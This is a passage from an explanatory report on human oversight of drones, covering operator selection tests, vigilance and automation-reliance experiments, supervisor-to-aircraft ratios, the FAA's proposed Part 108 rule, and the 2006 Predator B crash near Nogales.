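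A correlation of this size still leaves many errors in predicting who will pass. Of the 139 trainees, 104 (74.8%) passed. Carretta calculated that a minimum PCSM score of 25 would have screened out 12 of those who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2%. That rate implies that the minimum would also have turned away 11 people who passed, leaving 93 passes among 116 trainees. An air force with plenty of applicants might accept that exchange, but one that is short of pilots might prefer to pay for training the 12 who fail in order to keep the 11 who pass.

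Personality scores have added little to these predictions. In the most favourable result that Carretta and King report, adding personality scores to a formula for predicting whether trainees would pass or fail raised the share it classified correctly from 57.1% to 75.2%. They warn that some of this gain is probably due to chance, because the researchers tried many personality scales on a small sample. The improved figure is also only slightly better than the result of predicting that everyone would pass, which would have been right for 74.8% of Carretta's 139 trainees.

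Another Air Force study used a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness). It covered 170 officers in their first flight screening and 110 in instrument training. Officers who scored higher on openness tended to do worse, which is odd because the experts had asked for adaptability. Adding openness to the aptitude scores slightly improved the prediction of a training grade, but personality did not improve the prediction of who would complete the course.

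These correlations may understate how useful the tests are, because researchers only have results for people who were selected. Carretta and King report that Air Force pilot trainees had an average IQ of 120 with a standard deviation of 6.63, compared with 100 and 15 among adults generally. If IQ correlated with performance at 0.3 among all adults, this narrower spread would reduce the correlation among trainees to about 0.14.

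Applicants exaggerate their good qualities on personality questionnaires. Air traffic controllers did this less when the results could not affect their jobs. Applicants can also practice for aptitude tests. Coyne and colleagues (2025) found that practice makes tests of spatial ability and attention less accurate at predicting performance in military flight training, and that unofficial preparation software can copy a new test within days.

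### How much selection can gain

The benefit of a test depends on how well it predicts performance and on how choosy the employer can be. If scores and performance follow normal distributions, the average gain in performance from accepting only the highest scorers is

gain = r × φ(z)/s

Here r is the correlation between score and performance, s is the share of applicants accepted, z is the cut-off score in standard deviations from the average, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top 30% of applicants, z is 0.524 and φ(z) is 0.348. Dividing φ(z) by s, or 0.3, gives 1.16, so the people accepted score on average 1.16 standard deviations above the average applicant. If r is also 0.3, they perform about 0.35 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The table gives the gain for other cases, including Carretta's correlation of 0.48.

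| Share of applicants accepted | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A gain of 0.35 standard deviations is useful, but the performance of selected and randomly chosen applicants would still overlap a lot. Someone selected this way would outperform a random applicant about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the test were worthless. An employer who has to hire nearly everyone who applies gains very little even from a good test.

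Suppose applicants catch 70% of the machine's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a test correlates at 0.3 with this catch rate. Selecting the top 30% of scorers would raise the average catch rate to about 73.5%. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, uncaught errors would fall from 0.30% to 0.265% of all cases, as long as the new overseers don't overturn more correct actions. The Air Force studies don't give the correlation needed for a real calculation, because they compare test scores with training results, not with how many errors people later catch.

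### Passing a course and doing the job

Training results are a convenient measure of success, but training can require different abilities from the job. The early stages of Air Force drone training emphasise skills that pilots of crewed aircraft traditionally need, so it is unsurprising that tests designed for those pilots predict who does well in these stages.

Carretta and King argue that this may also explain the weak results for personality. In a study of US Army trainees, ability tests best predicted technical proficiency, while personality best predicted effort and leadership. A course that grades only technical skill would miss the second effect. This is a reasonable defence of personality tests, but it needs evidence from drone crews at work. Tests can also fail to predict later performance. *The predictive validity of cognitive ability and personality tests toward police on-the-job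 training* followed 106 Norwegian police trainees and found that neither kind of test predicted how instructors rated their work two years after selection.

The Norwegian police have also tried tests for selecting drone pilots. Johnsen and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of Norwegian police drone operators*, studied 129 officers who had applied for a drone course. In a simulator, each officer had to hold a drone steady one metre above four marked spots in turn, for ten seconds each. The software maintained the drone's height but let it drift sideways, so the officer had to correct it constantly. The researchers measured how long the task took, and an expert rated how well the officer handled the drone.

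Spatial orientation, tested by having the officers mentally rotate patterned cubes, explained about 10% of the variation in both measures. Selective attention, the ability to pick out relevant shapes and ignore others, explained another 3% to 4%. Logical reasoning was also related to performance but explained no further variation once these two were accounted for. Neither sustained attention nor memory for symbols on a map was related to performance.

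The result for sustained attention is weak evidence about oversight. Each simulator trial lasted at most six minutes and kept the officer busy. The attention test itself was closer to a supervisor's work, since officers watched a dot move round a circle for 28 minutes and pressed a key when it skipped a step. But the test scored how quickly they reacted to the skips they noticed, and for a supervisor the number missed matters more. Johnsen and colleagues accept that their flights may have been too short to strain attention and suggest using the test to exclude people with very low scores. SCHUHFRIED, the company whose tests the police used, now offers a set for drone pilots that it developed partly with this study in mind.

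*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* describes an earlier experiment that also involved flying by hand, in which McKinley and colleagues tested ten experienced pilots, ten experienced gamers and ten other people. The pilots were no better than the gamers at landing a simulated drone. In a war game that required quick responses to several incoming threats, the gamers did better than both other groups. McKinley and colleagues concluded that gaming helps with some of the tasks in flying a drone, especially those that need coordination. With ten people per group, however, the experiment was likely to detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it may well have missed an advantage the pilots had at landing.

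### Two hours with four simulated drones

Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the Air Force Research Laboratory studied personality using a task much closer to supervision. They trained 131 psychology students for about an hour, then had each look after four simulated drones for two hours. The software planned and flew the routes, while the students answered messages, watched for unidentified aircraft and checked the images the drones sent back.

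The students did two kinds of task with the images, 60 of each. In the counting task, they had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other symbols, and the software highlighted its suggested answer. In the strike task, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had marked only enemy tanks, which differed slightly from friendly ones in dimensions and gun length. They then authorised or refused a strike. In both tasks they had to confirm or change the software's recommendation, so they were in the loop. The software was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

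Students with the more reliable software got more answers right, by about 0.54 standard deviations in the counting task and 0.58 in the strike task, based on the published test results. They also accepted many more of the software's recommendations and rated their workload lower, at 32 out of 100 compared with 40. Their higher scores do not necessarily mean they supervised the software better, because a student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 86.7% of the time with the more reliable version and 60% with the less reliable one.

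The researchers divided the two hours into eight periods of 15 minutes. The next table gives the change in accuracy since the first period, in standard deviations.

| Minutes | Counting, reliable software | Counting, unreliable software | Strikes, reliable software | Strikes, unreliable software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | 0.37 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
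| 45–60 | −0.81 | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Accuracy in the strike task fell during the second hour, most sharply among students with unreliable software. The researchers attribute the decline to a vigilance decrement that began later than the usual half hour, perhaps because the work was light. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, and they think this was because the students could see on the map that the flights were nearly over and made a final effort.

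Fatigue is probably only part of the explanation. Each period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few difficult ones could have lowered everybody's score. In the counting task, both groups did badly in the second and fourth periods and better in the third, which looks more like a difference in the images than a steady loss of attention. The software's reliability also varied slightly between periods. Showing each student the same images in a different order could separate these effects from fatigue.

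As the students tired, they accepted fewer and fewer of the software's recommendations in the strike task, especially when it was unreliable. The researchers had predicted that tired students would rely on it more to save effort. Given how often the software was right, the students accepted too many recommendations at the start and too few by the end. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that checking the software became an extra chore, so tired students began to ignore it. The students may also have noticed its mistakes, but that would not explain why they ended up accepting too few recommendations. Fatigue may therefore raise an overseer's false override rate as well as make them miss errors.

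None of the Big Five traits predicted students' accuracy, acceptance of the software's advice or number of unanswered images beyond what chance would produce. With 131 people, a test of a single correlation would have detected a true value of 0.3 about 94% of the time, but a true value of 0.1 only about a fifth of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong effect of personality in this task, but not against a weak one.

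Personality did predict how the students felt. Those who scored higher on neuroticism reported more distress (r = 0.29), and the more conscientious students reported less (r = −0.35). More distressed students were less accurate in the strike task when the software was unreliable, but more accurate when it was reliable. The students described their feelings after the task, so those with unreliable software may have been distressed because they had done badly. The researchers also write that distressed students left more images unanswered, but the coefficients they publish are negative, which would mean the opposite, so that finding is best left aside.

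*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) reports somewhat different results from the same simulator. People with more video gaming experience performed better and felt less distress. Conscientious people were more engaged and did better when the work was demanding. But in the two-hour experiment, gender and skill at shooting games together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The difference could be due to the demands of the job, since conscientiousness and gaming skill may help people cope with a rush of tasks but not with two quiet hours. If so, an employer would need to know whether it was hiring for busy or quiet shifts.

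### People, training or the task

Carretta and King complain that engineers focus on the system's design and neglect its users' abilities, and that the usual response to problems in service is more training. They argue for choosing people carefully from the start, partly because a badly designed system is difficult and costly to fix once it is in use. They acknowledge that selection cannot be considered alone, since clumsy automation makes the work harder and requires more capable people or more training.

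The Florida researchers say their findings do not support choosing operators by personality. They instead recommend displays that make the software's advice more noticeable, training in how to use it, and ways of keeping people motivated on long missions. Their results conflict with the proposal by Wheatcroft and colleagues to select drone supervisors for low neuroticism and high conscientiousness. Those traits were associated with confidence in the Liverpool study and with less distress in the Florida study, but not with better decisions in either.

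There is still a case for considering temperament. Students do one session and go home, while a drone crew may do the work for years, and the Florida researchers suggest that people who find it especially distressing may be more likely to leave. If so, selecting for temperament could help retain crews, which is a separate aim from catching more errors.

Task design seems a better place to start than selection for improving decisions, because a good display helps everyone who uses it, whereas selection helps only if there are more applicants than places. This judgement rests on incomplete evidence, since none of these studies compared selection, training and design in the same experiment. The evidence for aptitude tests is strongest for the narrower purpose of reducing failures in training.

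### What is missing for civilian pilots

It is uncertain how much of this applies outside the armed forces. Military research mostly concerns large fixed-wing aircraft flown by a crew, while a civilian pilot often flies a small rotorcraft alone and within sight. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a review from UNSW Canberra, found few if any selection tests designed for civilian drone pilots, apart from the Norwegian police programme. Nobody knows whether the existing tests for airline and military pilots would work for civilian drone pilots. The research base is also thin. Of more than 97,000 publications on drones since 2000, a search found 959 that also concerned human factors.

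Researchers have begun by asking civilian pilots what the job requires, and have run into the same difficulty the Air Force had. In a German survey, 88 professional drone pilots rated 38 competencies and considered all of them critically important. Such a list can help someone plan a course, but it doesn't help an employer choose between two applicants.

Many civilian pilots are primarily surveyors, builders or camera operators, and the drone is one of their tools. For them, a safe flight can still fail if it doesn't produce usable data. When researchers checked the data from 34 flights that assessed damage after Hurricane Ian, they found errors in all but three, and five flights produced nothing usable. The errors were about as common on autonomous flights as on manual ones. Some came from how the pilot set up the software before take-off, and others from how the pilot handled the files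 after landing.

Researchers interviewed 22 experienced drone pilots in Hong Kong's construction industry, and most said their training had been inadequate. It had concentrated on photography, and often on conditions in other countries, rather than on flying around building sites. The review recommends general training for all pilots, followed by modules for particular jobs, with regular practice for emergencies. It also calls for research into whether the competencies that experts list predict which civilian pilots have accidents, and for long-term studies of how pilots' skills change as the aircraft do more of the flying.

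## One person supervising several aircraft: experiments and the proposed US rule

A commercial drone pilot in the United States may normally fly only one aircraft at a time, and someone must keep it in sight. These limits come from Part 107, the federal rule for drones under 55 pounds, which also requires a certified remote pilot in command for each flight. Companies can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to waive either limit. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this patchwork of waivers has made it hard for companies to expand and has slowed innovation.

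The main reason to have one person supervise several drones is to cut labour costs. Suppose a pilot costs a delivery company $40 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. With one drone per pilot, the pilot adds $13.33 to the cost of a delivery. With three drones, the pilot adds $4.44, and with ten, $1.33. Most of the saving comes from the first few extra drones. Going from one drone to three saves $8.89 a delivery, while going from ten to twenty saves 67 cents. A company therefore has a strong reason to give each pilot a few drones, but much less reason to increase that to dozens.

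### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can look after with a figure called the fan-out:

aircraft per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can safely fly without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. If each drone can fly safely for 9 minutes after 1 minute of attention, the person has time for 9 other drones before returning to the first. One person can therefore supervise 10 drones, which is a fan-out of 10.

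This assumes that the drones take turns, with each one needing attention just as the person finishes with the last. Queueing theory has a more realistic model, which engineers have long used for a mechanic looking after several machines. It lets the neglect and interaction times vary at random around their averages (following exponential distributions) and has the person deal with requests in the order they arrive. With N drones, the chance that a drone needing attention finds n others ahead of it is proportional to

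(N − 1)!/(N − 1 − n)! × (interaction time/neglect time)ⁿ

For three drones, this gives an 80% chance that no drone is ahead, an 18% chance that one is and a 2% chance that two are. On average, 0.22 drones are ahead and each takes a minute, so the average wait is 13 seconds. The table gives the results for larger numbers of drones. The last column adds half a minute to each interaction for switching, because a supervisor who turns to a different drone first has to work out where it is and what it is doing.

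| Drones per person | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Average wait with switching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 13 s | 29 s |
| 5 | 39% | 31 s | 1 min 14 s |
| 7 | 56% | 58 s | 2 min 23 s |
| 10 | 78% | 2 min 1 s | 5 min 11 s |

With ten drones and no switching time, a drone that has used up the time it can safely fly alone waits another two minutes on average, even though the person is idle 17% of the time. Adding the switching time to the fan-out formula lowers the estimate from 10 drones to 7, but with seven drones, each would still wait more than two minutes on average.

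The model also treats the drones as independent, but a storm or a fault in satellite navigation can affect many at once, just as a power cut can leave dozens of robotaxis needing help together. If ten drones each need a minute of the supervisor's attention at the same moment, the last waits nine minutes, compared with two minutes if there are three drones. Even two minutes is too long for a drone converging with another aircraft, so hazards of that kind need an automatic response however few drones each person supervises.

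A drone that drifts off course without raising an alarm doesn't enter the queue until somebody notices, which adds a further delay.

### Experiments with military operators

That last delay depends heavily on the display. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of simulator studies with experienced military drone operators. In the first, five operators each monitored the engine, communications and other systems of five drones. They could see only one drone's readings at a time and compared them with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, so a full round took 25. They needed 3 minutes on average to notice that a drone had left its route and 13 to find the source of a fault, and they said they could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

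The researchers then displayed all the drones together and marked any reading outside its normal range. Checking a drone now took 2 minutes, and the operators detected most faults within about 5 seconds. Next, the researchers reduced each drone to a single icon on a map and added an alert for when a drone left its route. With this display, the operators managed 15 to 17 drones and noticed within 5 seconds when one left its route.

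The researchers then added graphs of how each reading had changed. Operators found the source of a fault in under 5 minutes in 95% of cases, but the number of drones they could supervise fell to about ten because diagnosis took more of their attention. How many drones a person can supervise therefore depends on whether they only have to notice a fault or also diagnose it. The same five people used every version in turn, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

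Directing the drones' cameras was much harder than monitoring the drones' health. Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end.

Porat and colleagues responded by building decision aids. An operator could sketch a path for a camera to follow, list points for it to revisit, link two drones so that one followed the other, or steer a drone by pointing its camera. They then compared one operator with these aids to a team of three without them. Both the single operator and the team used three drones to report vehicles entering and leaving a building and to follow suspicious ones. Eight operators took part.

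| | Team of three, no aids | One operator with aids |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle exits | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicle entrances | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspect vehicles | 0% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reports of the same vehicle | 25% | 8% |
| Time to stabilise the mission | 13 min | 3.5 min |

The single operator missed three times as many entrances and exits, but had nobody to coordinate with, so the mission settled down in about a quarter of the time and there were far fewer duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues judged that the team did significantly better overall (p < 0.01). Eight people are only enough for two separate teams of three, so the exact percentages could easily differ with other operators.

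The comparison also mixes two changes, since the single operator had better tools as well as no team. In an earlier test with two drones, giving a single operator these tools cut the stabilisation time from 6 minutes to 2, but misses stayed at about 3% and duplicate reports at 5%. The tools therefore probably explain part of the single operator's quick start, and a team that had them might also start faster. The fall in duplicate reports seems to come from working alone.

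Whether a 3% miss rate is acceptable depends on why someone is watching. Suppose an army has three operators and three buildings to guard, and 100 vehicles pass each building. The operators would notice 99 vehicles if they worked as a team at one building, and 291 if each guarded one building alone with three drones. For surveillance, the second arrangement is far better. A delivery company's drones, however, need watching only because they are flying. If the vehicles in this example were faults, putting more drones in the air would raise the company's missed faults from one to nine. Its deliveries would only triple, so each delivery would be three times as likely to involve a missed fault.

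Four drones were too many for single operators, who felt lost in front of four video feeds and in some cases ignored one. Teams of four also struggled, because they talked constantly to coordinate and often reported the same vehicle several times.

The clearest evidence on switching between tasks comes from ground robots. Two people scanning a border fence with one robot, one driving and the other watching for hazards, missed 2% of hazards on the fence and took 3 seconds to identify one. A single person doing both jobs missed 5% and took 9 seconds. A single person who only watched missed 3% while following the cameras of five robots. Switching between two kinds of work on one robot seems to have hurt performance more than doing one kind of work across five. Only three people did the solo tests, so this is suggestive at best.

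Porat and colleagues collected earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can control, which vary mainly with how much say the person keeps. One person could control four or five vehicles when the software had to wait for approval of each proposal, and eight to twelve when it acted unless the person vetoed the proposal within a set time. Much of the gain in these studies therefore comes from moving the person from approving proposals ("in the loop") to vetoing them ("on the loop"), where a missed veto has the same effect as approval. Porat and colleagues themselves recommend two drones per operator, three at busy moments, and up to six if the person is only supervising and the drones cover related areas.

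Civil aviation has begun to test similar numbers of aircraft per supervisor. In 2026, NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing pilotless air taxis, completed a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, reports that the aircraft flew set routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, among simulated conventional traffic. The supervisor talked directly to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures, and had to handle both routine flights and problems.

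The researchers measured how quickly the supervisors answered radio calls, how long tasks were delayed, how well the supervisors knew what was happening and how hard they felt they were working. These measures suit the problem, since the delays would show how far real supervision falls short of the fan-out estimate. Ryan reports no results for them, so the exercise is not yet evidence that a ratio of one to three is safe. It does show that NASA takes that ratio seriously, and NASA links it to rising cargo demand, operating costs and a shortage of pilots.

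### What Part 108 would change

The FAA (2025) proposed a much larger change on 7 August 2025. Its proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) for work such as package delivery, farming and surveying. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out the main terms. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load and would fly at or below 400 feet. Companies with small fleets and lower risks would need a permit, while those with larger, heavier or faster drones would need a certificate. To grant a certificate, the FAA would examine the company more thoroughly and require a formal system for managing safety.

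Part 108 would replace the remote pilot in command with an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. Each company would appoint a supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety and security of all its flights and for staff training. The coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate of any kind.

The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as explaining that, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". This reverses the FAA's 2013 position that each drone needs its own pilot, and it departs from ICAO standards, which keep a remote pilot in command.

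Some flights might not even have a flight coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists both an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator as requirements for companies with a certificate, but according to DroneXL, a company would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If a manufacturer persuaded the FAA that its drone could fly unwatched, there could therefore be no one monitoring the flight. The operations supervisor would still be responsible for it, but might be doing something else while it took place.

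#### How many aircraft per person

The proposal sets no general number of drones per coordinator. According to Autonomy Global (2025), an industry publication, a coordinator may be assigned no more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. DroneXL adds that the manufacturer would determine whether one person may supervise several of its drones, and that the FAA would individually evaluate proposals to fly more than one.

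The wording about emergencies matters because one person can handle fewer drones when they all need help at once. On an ordinary day, a person might supervise ten drones if each needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone. If a storm hit them all and each needed a minute of help, the company would have to limit the person to three drones if no drone is to wait more than two minutes. Such a limit works only if someone tests it with several drones in trouble at the same time. Manufacturers can sell more drones if each person can run more of them, so they have little reason to choose the hardest test. Much would therefore depend on what evidence the FAA demands.

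Experts interviewed for Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* criticised the proposal for inconsistencies in when it would let one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones. It would allow this, for example, when the system has passed a particular validation check. Under a case-by-case approach, a good display can justify more aircraft per supervisor, as it did in the military health-monitoring study, but two companies with similar drones may end up with different limits.

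#### How much control remains

Flight coordinators would have few ways to fly the aircraft themselves. According to the passages DroneXL quotes, the FAA's "simplified user interaction" requirement would rule out designs that rely on pedals, a stick, a yoke or a throttle, including the joystick hand controllers hobbyists use. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be allowed only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading.

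Having fewer controls suits the task of watching several drones. Nobody can steer one drone by hand while looking after four others, and even a coordinator with a single drone would be steering through a delayed link. It also avoids Bainbridge's problem of fading manual skills, because the job no longer requires them. In the error-rate formula, fewer controls should lower the false override rate, since the coordinator has fewer ways to interfere with a drone that is behaving correctly.

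But the limited commands also limit the catch rate, because a coordinator may notice a problem and have no command that would help. Suppose a coordinator notices 80% of the machine's errors, but the available commands can correct only half of those. The catch rate is then 40%, and without new commands, training coordinators to notice more errors could raise it to 50% at most. The proposal assumes that the software's emergency procedures will handle the rest. This may be reasonable for a small drone over farmland, where a controlled landing is nearly always possible, but it is a bigger assumption for a drone weighing more than half a ton.

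The training requirements are correspondingly light. A flight coordinator would need five hours' supervised experience on the make and model within the past year, but no medical certificate. The transport security agency would check coordinators' backgrounds. They could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with at least ten hours' continuous rest before a shift and one day off a week. Given the vigilance decrement, 14 hours is a long time to watch drones that seldom need help. The limits resemble those for people whose work keeps them busy, and the FAA could improve them by also limiting how long a coordinator watches without a break.

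### From the licensed pilot to the company

The FAA describes the proposed arrangement as a "corporate responsibility model". Under Part 107, the FAA tests whether each pilot knows the rules, and the pilot is responsible for the flight. Part 108 would instead have the FAA approve the company, which would have to make sure its staff are competent. Commercial UAV News calls this arguably the most significant change for the industry.

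There is a good argument for holding the company responsible rather than the coordinator. The company buys the drones, decides how many each coordinator supervises, sets the shifts and chooses how much training to pay for. A coordinator who misses a fault because three other drones needed attention has little control over these decisions. Holding that person responsible would create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to find out how many drones a coordinator can safely supervise and to stay below that number.

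The argument against leaving these staff unlicensed is that a licence protects the person who holds it as well as the public. A licensed pilot in command can refuse a flight, and a company that wants to overrule the pilot must find another with the same qualification and duty. A flight coordinator with five hours' experience is much easier to replace. The operations supervisor has more authority, but would not be certified by the FAA either and works for a company that saves money with every additional drone per person. Airlines have certificates and their pilots also have licences. The FAA could have done the same here with a simple licence for coordinators, though this would have burdened companies that need a lot of them quickly.

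The FAA would have to rely on its own inspections for some of the oversight that licensing provides now. Companies would report lost links, loss of control, unplanned landings, and any flight that causes more than $500 of damage. They would also record the time and duration of each flight and the names of the people assigned to it. An inspector could use those records to work out how many drones each coordinator was watching when something went wrong. That would make it possible to compare accident rates at different ratios of drones to coordinators, which no simulator study has done. The FAA's summary does not mention any duty to report how often coordinators intervened unnecessarily, so the false override rate would probably remain unknown.

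Supporters of the proposal mostly emphasise what the flights would make possible. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, provided the safety rules are right. Government officials said the proposal would give companies a predictable way to expand and help the United States keep its lead in drones.

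### Objections from pilots

Some drone pilots think the FAA is discarding a system that works. A proposal that DroneXL (2025) published in September would keep the Part 107 certificate and add a rating for flights beyond visual line of sight. Pilots would take extra training and a test of 40 to 60 questions, then renew the rating every two years. The proposal is based on the claim that years of successful waivers show Part 107 already suits low-risk flights.

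The rating would be cheaper for someone who works alone inspecting power lines and doesn't need an operations supervisor. Under Part 108 as proposed, that person could no longer apply for a Part 107 waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, and would get no automatic credit for their existing certificate. The rating would do less for a company with hundreds of drones, where the main risks come from staffing and software, which a test of each pilot's knowledge would not address. The two systems could coexist, with the rating for individuals and the certificate for fleets.

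Pilots of crewed aircraft have a different worry, about who must give way. Under the proposal, Part 108 drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position with ADS-B Out, a device many aircraft carry. But crewed aircraft without ADS-B Out or a similar device would in some circumstances have to give way to the drones. Ryan lists the exceptions, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

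The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the present rules that give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and to require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-spraying pilots, says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude.

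This objection is about oversight as much as traffic. Drones broadcast an identification signal, but DroneXL points out that crewed aircraft cannot receive it. The pilot of a crop duster would therefore have to spot the drone by eye while flying low and looking at the field. The flight coordinator could not see the crop duster either, unless the drone had sensors that detect aircraft which don't broadcast. With nobody able to prevent a collision, the rule would only determine who was at fault afterwards. Cheap position transmitters would remove most of the problem once nearly everyone who flies low had one. Until then, AOPA's position seems safer, although the sensors it calls for would make drones heavier and more expensive.

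In January 2026 the FAA responded to these complaints by reopening the comment period on right of way and on devices that make aircraft detectable. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments it had received discussed right of way, according to the FAA notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

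### A rule still under review

The FAA has not published the final version of Part 108. It sent the rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, and Congress had required publication by 7 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December. The FAA had also missed the deadline for publishing the proposal, by nearly 11 months. AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule immediately, because companies had planned around the date, and asked for a clear way for waiver holders to move to the new system.

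Nobody outside the government can therefore say what has changed. The reopened comment period suggests that the right-of-way provisions are the most likely to have changed. It did not cover flight coordinators, manual control or the number of drones per person, so those provisions may survive largely as proposed. However, the FAA has substantially altered proposals before. After comments on an earlier rule, it dropped a requirement for drones to identify themselves over a network.

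### The European method

European regulators start from the risk of the particular flight. Companies planning flights outside the lowest-risk category can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union's aviation safety agency adopted version 2.5 in 2025. The company rates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Measures that reduce either danger lower its rating. The two ratings together assign the flight to one of six levels. At higher levels, the company must provide stronger evidence that it has met a list of safety objectives, which cover crew training and protection against human error as well as the aircraft.

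Like the proposed Part 108, SORA does not set a number of drones per pilot, so a company that wants one person to supervise ten must justify this to its national authority. The clearest difference is that European law, besides making the company responsible for the operation, requires it to name a competent remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the company must instead allocate the pilot's duties properly among its staff and systems. A European company that removes the pilot therefore has to account for each duty separately, which makes it harder to overlook one.

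## Two drone crashes caused by the operator's intervention

An overseer who steps in can cause an accident as well as prevent one. In April 2006 a pilot flying a large drone for the US border agency shut off its fuel while trying to recover from a frozen screen. In June 2018 a British Army crew cut the engine of a drone that was already climbing away from a failed landing. Both aircraft crashed, but nobody was hurt. Investigators found nothing wrong with either engine.

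### The Predator B near Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) patrolled the country's southern border with the Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan. The manufacturer, General Atomics, maintained the aircraft and supplied the pilots, who worked in a ground control station at an army airfield in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the flight from the station's recordings and interviews. According to its *Brief of Accident* (2007), the station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second.

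Both consoles had a control called the condition lever, which did different things depending on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Engine stopped, propeller blades turned edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

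Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, the position that stops the engine when the console is flying the aircraft. A pilot who moved to the second console in flight therefore had to push the lever forward before taking control.

A log in the station showed that the consoles had frozen 16 times since the previous December, about once every eight days. On the evening of the flight, the first console would not connect to the aircraft. A technician phoned the manufacturer, whose staff had not seen the problem before and suggested swapping the main processor cards of the two consoles. This seemed to work, and the drone took off at 18:51, nearly two hours late.

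The pilot involved in the accident took over at 03:00 for his second turn of the night. Soon afterwards, the lower screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen readings. He asked the Border Patrol agent for the second console, and the agent left the station. The technician twice advised him to switch control. At some point the pilot also called his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the airfield, on his mobile phone.

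The emergency checklist for switching consoles had five items. The first two were to turn on the stability system and set the ignition to "hot", and the pilot checked both, though he wasn't using the checklist. The third was to match the condition lever to its position on the other console. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and failed to match the controls. The procedure also required a pilot in each seat. CBP expected the technician to act as the second pilot, but the technician did not.

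| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The recording has the lever in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the pilot's lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video |
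| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside |

The engine-out warning appeared four seconds after the switch, and the station kept its link to the aircraft for another two minutes. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but every warning used the same tone, and the technician assumed it meant the loss of the backup satellite link. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too.

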